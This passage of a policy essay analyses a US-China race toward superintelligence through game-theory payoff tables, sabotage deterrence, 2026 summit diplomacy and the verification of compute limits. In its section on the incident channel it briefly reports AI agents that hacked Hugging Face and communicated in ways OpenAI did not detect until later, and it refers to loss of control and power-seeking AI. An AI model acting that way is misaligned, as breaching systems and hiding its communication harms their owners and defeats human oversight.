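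Even after those two changes, a state never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect what cooperation and deterrence could achieve. Only then does a state do better by holding back, and only if its rival also holds back. The case against racing in their table therefore depends on the value of those alternatives. They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but this change alters the order of the outcomes, which they say does matter.

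The table may also understate the case against racing. It leaves out the possibility that human extinction would be far worse for a country than a rival's victory, and that possibility would count heavily against racing.

### Whether superintelligence would be decisive

A state's advantage from AI depends on how far behind its rivals are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A state with level-30 AI might overpower one with level-15 AI but not one with level-29 AI. Getting 15 levels ahead would be difficult, because rivals can copy a model's answers, steal its weights or sabotage the data centre where it runs. They put AI companies' security in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only the top level stops the best-resourced government hackers. A fast takeoff could still open up a large gap, but it would also make loss of control more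 likely, and no country gains a decisive advantage from an AI it doesn't control.

Even an enormous gap might not be enough against a nuclear power. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers with differing views on this and related questions, written for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. James Fearon, one of the contributors, doubts that AGI would end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. An attacker would have to find and disable every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead almost simultaneously, without ever being able to rehearse. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or even hide bombs in the attacker's country beforehand.

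Fearon uses North Korea to show how little wealth matters in such a contest. Its economy is tiny beside those of the United States and China, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If he is right, AGI could make the United States vastly richer than China but still leave it unable to conquer China.

Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people in charge of nuclear weapons, though he considers this fanciful. He offers no view on AI that acts on its own. Nuclear weapons deter governments by threatening their cities, but that threat might not deter a misaligned AI. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that one country could use AI to dominate another, but it has little bearing on whether people could lose control of AI.

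A critic could object that the case against racing is inconsistent because it treats a decisive advantage as great enough to provoke a war but not great enough to be worth winning. The objection doesn't apply to Katzke and Futerman, who assume a decisive advantage throughout. It is a fairer criticism of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who accept the assumption when counting the risks of racing but question it when counting the gains.

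Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that superintelligence would be decisive, and that a race would carry a 20% risk of war if it is and a 2% risk if it isn't. The overall risk of war is then 11%. Someone who halved the value of winning because superintelligence might not be decisive, but still counted a 20% risk of war, would overstate that risk by nine percentage points and make racing look worse than it is.

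However, the risk of war depends on what governments believe the technology can do, even if they are wrong. If Beijing wrongly thought that superintelligence would be decisive, America could face the full 20% risk with no decisive advantage to win. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. He doubts that Washington could do much to prevent such exaggeration, because companies and individuals who get more attention attract investment by making large claims. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", a phrase that Katzke and Futerman expect Chinese and Russian planners to take seriously.

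### Which game the two countries are playing

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows why informed people can disagree about whether to race. The United States and China each choose to race or hold back. Winning is worth 1, mutual restraint 0.8, losing 0.2 and a disaster 0. If both race and there is no disaster, each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 0.6 to each on average. A country that holds back while its rival races always loses, and a disaster would harm it just as much as its rival.

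| Chance of disaster | Value if the rival holds back | Value if the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% if one races, 30% if both do | Race 0.9, hold back 0.8 | Race 0.42, hold back 0.18 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 30% if one races, 50% if both do | Race 0.7, hold back 0.8 | Race 0.3, hold back 0.14 | Do the same as the rival |
| 30% if one races, 80% if both do | Race 0.7, hold back 0.8 | Race 0.12, hold back 0.14 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

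In the first row, a country that races alone has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and winning, which is worth 0.9. If both race, each gets 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. A country that holds back alone gets 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 0.42 each, although each would get 0.8 if both held back. A promise to hold back wouldn't help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

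In the second row, racing alone is too dangerous to be worth it, so each country will race if it expects the other to and hold back otherwise. This is a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game or a stag hunt, and Katzke and Futerman think it describes the race to superintelligence. A promise to hold back can help if the other side has enough reason to believe it.

With these payoffs, one game turns into the other when the risk of disaster from one side racing alone reaches 20%. If the rival was holding back, an adviser who put that risk at 15% would recommend racing, while one who put it at 25% would recommend holding back too, even if they agreed about everything else, including China. Much of the dispute over racing is about this number, which the forecasting panels didn't estimate.

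The model also shows how sure a government must be that its rival will hold back before holding back is the better choice. In the second row, it must be at least 62% sure. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which it needs to be only 11% sure, with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for both racing and 0 for holding back alone. They conclude that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still work, but this depends on their assumption that mutual restraint is five times as good as racing alone. A government that considered winning almost as good as mutual restraint would want much better checks.

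They accept that a rational government might sometimes race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse the decision, even if the technology remained just as dangerous.

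The choice also depends on how bad it is to lose. If losing were worth 0.6 instead of 0.2 in the second row, a country facing a racing rival would get 0.4 by racing and 0.42 by holding back, so it should hold back whatever the rival did. Fearon's view of nuclear weapons supports restraint whether or not the countries trust each other, because a country that expects to stay safe from conquest after losing has less reason to risk a disaster to avoid losing.

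The two governments may also disagree about the danger, and it takes only one that thinks the risk is low to start a race. If Washington believes the first row and Beijing the second, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, so Beijing's best reply is to race too.

Like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, real governments have more than two choices and can change their minds. Anthropic's plan to build a lead and use some of it to proceed more cautiously falls between racing and holding back. But its safety depends partly on which row China believes, because a China that would prefer mutual restraint could mistake the plan for racing.

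### How a race could lead to war

International relations scholars call this kind of mistake a security dilemma. A state arms itself to feel safer. Its rival can't tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, so it assumes the worst and arms itself too. Both end up less safe. AI makes the problem worse because much of the progress happens in private code and data. A state can count its rival's missile silos by satellite, but it can't judge the quality of its rival's algorithms that way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no real race to AGI in 2025 but feared that America could start one, a concern also raised in the Cairo Review.

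Mueller argues that a race would cause a war only if AI gave a government a motive to attack and deterrence then failed. Most discussion covers only the motive. An attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models or the people who build them. A missile strike on American data centres would be easy to trace and would invite retaliation. Covert sabotage is harder to deter because the attacker may expect to escape blame, though it usually does less damage. Mueller therefore expects all-out war between great powers to remain the easiest kind to deter, and worries about a small attack that escalates.

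He also points out that China may not want to attack. It could let American companies pay for the pioneering work, copy the results and try to put them to better use. That would fit Beijing's published plans, but it works only while China can catch up by copying. If a takeoff widened the gap too quickly, or if America stopped both theft and distillation, China would lose a good reason to wait. The security measures that protect the American lead could therefore make an attack more tempting, even though they also keep dangerous models away from criminals.

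Miles Brundage describes how a war could start without anyone choosing it. He compares it to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated systems reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Military AI systems might do the same, each treating the other's response as an attack, before leaders understood what was happening. This could occur even if no government believed in a decisive advantage.

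AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence without being superintelligent. If it became better at finding submarines and mobile launchers, governments would worry about losing their weapons in a first strike and might prepare to launch at shorter notice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that governments might react the same way if they merely believed a rival could find their weapons. Armed forces would have reasons to develop these tools even if nobody were trying to build AGI. A race would add to the danger mainly by speeding up their development and leaving less time to agree on limits.

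None of these papers estimates the probability of war. They argue convincingly that a government which believed it was about to lose everything would consider an attack, but China doesn't appear to believe that now. War would become much more likely if one country were visibly pulling ahead during a takeoff.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fear of an attack could prevent the race. A state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate.

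*Superintelligence Strategy*, as summarized in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, argues that a state that builds superintelligence could threaten its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and could endanger everyone if it loses control. Rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case, even if they disagree about how hard alignment is. Besides deterring such projects, Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and keep their own country competitive.

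The threat of sabotage works only if a state knows what its rivals are building. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for about six weeks before announcing it, so a government that watched only public releases would have reacted too late. Satellites can see giant data centres, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers pass today's frontier without one. Sabotage would then delay superintelligence but not prevent it. They also worry that a state could fire missiles at a data centre after wrongly concluding that its rival was training a dangerous system there.

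Governments would also have to agree roughly on what would trigger an attack. AI research is being automated gradually, so there is no obvious moment when a project becomes intolerable. A red line at fully automated research might come too late to enforce. If the line were instead a doubling of the pace of progress, which METR thinks Anthropic has already reached, China would have grounds for an attack today. Mueller adds that a precise red line lets a rival go right up to it, although a vague one is easier to misread. Each side must also believe that the other cares enough to act, and a government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously won't expect a rival to bomb a data centre to prevent it.

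Better security makes escalation more likely. As companies protect their data centres from spies and hackers, rivals lose the milder ways to interfere and may have only missiles left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that even in wartime, states have carried out rather few cyberattacks with a large effect. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme would be more stable if both countries kept their AI projects vulnerable on purpose. But the leading developers need much better security to prevent theft, and Mueller points out that keeping American AI vulnerable would be physically and politically difficult because it is spread across several private companies.

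The threat of retaliation in kind might not deter an attack either. A state that is losing the race could be willing to sacrifice its own weaker AI projects to destroy the leader's. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook to take a queen in chess. To deter such a state, the leader would have to threaten it with something worse than damage to its AI industry, and that threat would bring both sides closer to war.

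In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics of the scheme and recall the original paper's prediction that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage. If that prediction is right, states will make these threats whether or not anyone adopts deterrence as a policy, and the objections about detection and red lines describe dangers that racing already brings. But even a correct prediction of threats isn't evidence that they will keep the peace. That would depend on stabilising measures, such as reliable ways to communicate and to see what the other side is doing.

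Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remain undecided about deterrence, which could buy time for alignment research and for an agreement. It could also encourage each country to train AI to prevail over a hostile rival, which might make power-seeking AI more likely. They recommend cooperation with more confidence because it doesn't require anyone to threaten an attack.

A critique from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. If the first state to deploy AGI wins everything, each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. The critique calls this the "suicide region", where both governments know the technology is dangerous but fear even more that the other will get it first. It concludes that they will race even if the chance of catastrophe is high.

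In the model above, that conclusion holds only for a government that expects its rival to race. If the risk of disaster is 50% when both race, racing is the better reply to a racing rival, with a payoff of 0.3 against 0.14 for holding back. But if the rival holds back and racing alone carries a 30% risk, holding back is better. The Lowy critique also treats the risk of extinction as easy to ignore because everyone shares it. But a government would suffer the full harm of a disaster even if others suffered too, so a rational one would count all of that harm. The suicide region is a real possibility, but it would result from distrust and low estimates of the danger, since a winner-takes-all prize isn't enough to create it.

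### Whether faster development could be safer

Sarah Kreps disagrees with the common view that speed makes conflict more likely. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge one another. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. A faster and more open transition could shorten the dangerous period.

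AGI might help to prevent crises. Kreps imagines systems that show leaders how a blockade or sanctions could escalate and how the other side would probably interpret them. If both governments used similar forecasts, they might misunderstand each other less often. Fearon gives a reason to doubt this. Nobody can test predictions about a war that has never happened, so leaders would find it hard to tell a good forecast from a misleading one. Two governments that trusted the same bad forecast could also make the same mistake.

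Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as on speed, because she assumes that governments can see roughly how much compute rivals are using and how well their models perform. A race makes that harder, since each side wants to hide its best ideas. Kreps acknowledges that a state which is open while its rival keeps secrets could put itself at a disadvantage. Fast development in secret would combine Brundage's worry about haste with her worry about ignorance, and governments might have only weeks to decide whether a rival was about to become unstoppable.

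Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, long enough that shortening the uncertain period could make a large difference. The AI Futures Project now expects fully automated AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, so the period she fears might be short without any extra effort to speed up. The openness she wants is much less evident. Chinese officials who want to know how fast Anthropic is moving would have to rely on the redacted version of METR's study or on espionage.

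## Talks and limits between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China now have a dialogue on AI, and they have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither has agreed to slow down or to use less compute. A binding limit would require each country to let the other check its data centres, and negotiating that limit could take longer than the five years left before the end of 2031.

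### What the leaders have agreed

President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covered only that use of AI and did not set up inspections.

AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's government then confirmed that the two countries would hold formal talks on governing it. Both worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). According to Fudan University (2026), the summit made talks on AI more pragmatic. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, said in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that the summit produced almost nothing on science and technology. Both judgements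 are reasonable, since an agreement to talk is some progress even if it settles nothing.

The next summit, in Washington on September 24, produced more. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for "SI incidents", in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet also said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term instead of "AI", but China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reported a Chinese spokesperson as saying that Beijing respected the American wording, which does not commit Beijing to using it. The difference is harmless in a dialogue, but a treaty limiting "super intelligence" would have to specify whether it covered every chatbot or only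 systems far beyond today's.

It is hard to tell how seriously the leaders discussed the subject. Trump told reporters that they had talked about it at length, but also that they hadn't spent much time on it.

In New York on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

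Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government is known to have published this understanding in writing. Rediff (2026) also reports the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That account does not mention military decisions.

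Bessent first said the understanding was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a person, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone that chose its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. In September the Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Those plans may be compatible with the understanding if an officer approves each major operation, but that approval would be a weak safeguard if the officer had only ten seconds to decide.

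Trade talks have moved faster than talks on AI since Shenzhen. A working group on farm trade met in Beijing on November 23 and 24 (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). The AI dialogue doesn't appear to have held a comparable meeting by early December. The two presidents expect to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What a warning channel can do

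The incident channel could help most if an AI escaped in one country and attacked something in the other. If a swarm of AI agents like the one that hacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese electricity company, Beijing might take this for an American attack, and a prompt call from Washington could prevent retaliation. But Washington would have to know what had happened, and OpenAI did not discover how its agents had been communicating until after the hack. Beijing would also have to believe the explanation, and it might doubt it because a government that had ordered the attack would have reason to blame a runaway AI.

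The two governments haven't said publicly which incidents they would report. Before the September summit, American officials proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Hugging Face hack might not have qualified, because the developer and the victim were both private American companies. It also isn't clear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

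Exchanging testing methods could also reduce accidents, especially if it led Chinese companies to run tests they now skip or publish results they now keep private. But a developer can test a model thoroughly and still train the next one as fast as possible. The channel and the dialogue mainly reduce the chance that an accident leads to a war. They do much less about loss of control, because a warning is useful only if people can still act on it.

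### Why neither government will slow down

Trump's main reason is that he thinks the winner of the race will take everything. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said after Shenzhen (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). In September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", but in November he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety rules. He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

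Bessent says AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best protection is for American companies to stay at the frontier. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, objects to international limits in principle. He wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

Bessent's argument is against the United States slowing down alone. It is weaker against a limit that also binds China, because such a limit could leave the American lead intact. Kratsios's objection and Trump's concern about lost value still apply to a shared limit.

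Beijing has been less explicit. Trump claimed before the September summit that leaving AI alone was "China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi, however, said publicly that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted as some openness to setting boundaries. But he is not reported to have offered a limit on training or compute, and China has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

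The Chinese case against slowing down rests mostly on Beijing's suspicion that the United States is seeking technological dominance. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected tighter controls to follow, according to Asia Times (2026). The November restrictions on overseas compute probably confirmed this suspicion. The US Commerce Department issued them three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

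The two countries would therefore disagree about who should give up more under a shared limit. If America has seven times as much compute as China, halving both countries' compute would preserve that ratio. If both were instead capped at China's present level, America would lose six-sevenths of its compute and China would lose none. Washington would prefer the halving and Beijing the cap. America could offer to relax its export controls in return for a limit that preserved its lead, but China would then have more chips if the agreement collapsed.

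### What a binding limit would need

The two governments would first have to choose what to limit. Dangerous abilities are the most relevant target, but developers often discover them only after training. The speed of progress is even harder to measure, as the wide range of METR's estimate for Anthropic shows. Compute is the easiest to measure because it depends on chips, buildings and electricity.

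For *AI 2040: Plan A*, its proposal for how to proceed, the AI Futures Project explicitly simulated the training of the leading model to estimate how policies that reduce the compute available for AI development would affect progress. In the simulation, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index currently rise by about 15 points a year. If roughly half of that comes from better algorithms, as AI 2027 assumed, a limit that froze training compute without affecting software would slow the rise to seven or eight points a year. To slow AI further, the limit would also have to cover the compute that researchers use for experiments.

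Each country would then declare its chips and where they are. Inspectors could compare the declarations with sales records, chip factories' output and data centres' electricity use. They would have to count chips by user as well as by location, because Chinese companies rent American chips in Southeast Asia. The starting inventory would be a serious problem, because published estimates of China's share of world compute range from under 6% to 12%. China could leave out half of its chips and its declaration could still look plausible.

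Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. A data centre can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and neither government would hand over model weights to prove which. The developer could keep a log of its computations, along with coded fingerprints of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would choose parts of the log at random and have them rerun on equipment both sides had examined. If the results didn't match the fingerprints, the log would be false.

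Reinforcement learning makes this harder because a model in training spends much of its time producing answers, as it would for customers. The agreement might therefore also restrict connections between groups of chips, since large training runs usually need chips to exchange data very quickly. No two rival governments have yet relied on such a system, so Washington and Beijing would have to build and test one before the limit could depend on it.

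Finally, the agreement would have to specify in advance what happens after a suspected breach, because penalties that took a year to negotiate would come too late. The accused country might have a few days to explain and a few weeks to admit inspectors. If it refused, the other country could resume training.

In Gan's model of competing companies, each month of head start multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.08. If one of two evenly matched rivals cheated undetected for two months, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 54%. Twelve months would raise it to about 72%. The model describes companies competing for a market, so these figures are only a rough guide for states, and Gan has a separate 2026 paper on verified restraint between countries. The figures do fit Fudenberg and Koh's result that restraint depends on detecting a breach quickly.

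### Secret projects and better algorithms

A country could sign the agreement and continue in secret, but at present a frontier project would be difficult to hide. Suppose the limit were 10²⁷ operations for a single training run, and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training. A run at the limit would need about 290,000 chips for 100 days. It would be very hard to conceal that many chips, or the power they use.

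Hiding 10,000 chips would be much easier. The alleged Supermicro smuggling case involved $2.5 billion of servers, which would contain more than 60,000 chips if each chip, including its share of the server, cost $40,000.

Better algorithms would make a small hidden site more useful every year. The table shows how long 10,000 such chips would take to train a model that matches one trained at the limit on the day the agreement began, assuming for illustration that algorithmic progress cut the compute required to a third each year.

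| Time since the agreement began | Operations required | Time needed with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10²⁷ | 7.9 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 years |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 11 months |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 months |

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the limit. If the aim is to stop either country from gaining a decisive lead, a hidden site of this size is a modest threat, because the declared projects would benefit from better algorithms too, and a training run at the limit would still use 29 times as many chips as the hidden site. But if the aim is to keep everyone below a dangerous level of ability, the limit has to fall as algorithms improve, and inspectors have to look for smaller sites. In that case, a compute limit could give alignment researchers several more years, but it couldn't work indefinitely.

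The calculation also assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. Automated research could speed this up, so that three years of improvement might take only one or two. Limiting compute for experiments would slow it down, because researchers would test fewer ideas. An agreement would therefore work better if it began before AI had taken over most of the research.

Distrust doesn't rule out an agreement, since inspections exist because governments don't trust each other. Inspections help to solve the assurance problem, in which a country would hold back if it were confident that its rival would too. The more serious difficulty is that they reveal sensitive information. A list of every large data centre would be useful to a spy, and in a crisis it would be a list of targets. Each government might therefore refuse access even if it wanted the limit. Technical checks that reveal little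 beyond how much training a site has done would reduce this problem, though the site's location would no longer be secret.

### Whether there is time

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, shows how long a verified agreement can take. Talks began in November 1981. Soviet negotiators walked out two years later, and talks didn't resume until 1985. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987, it came into force the following June, and the two countries destroyed the last banned missiles in 1991.

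If talks on AI began in December 2026 and took as long as those for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the leaders would sign an agreement in about December 2032, a year after the five-year window closes. But political deadlock caused much of the delay in the INF talks. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal on intermediate-range missiles also cover American missile defences. The two countries signed the treaty about nine months later, and it took effect 15 months after his decision. At that pace, a similar decision now would bring a limit on AI into force in about March 2028.

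That would be early enough if AGI arrives in the 2030s or later, but it would come after the fully automated AI research that the AI Futures Project expects in 2027. The comparison may also be optimistic, because missiles are easier to define and count than training runs, and the negotiators in the 1980s could draw on earlier arms-control agreements. Washington and Beijing needn't wait for a treaty, though. Each could order its own companies to report large training runs, or announce a temporary ceiling that it would keep only while the other did. Such measures would be easier to cheat on, but they could start within months.

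The treaty's end also shows how slow enforcement can be. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. Those five years are about as long as the whole period in which the AI agreement would have to work.
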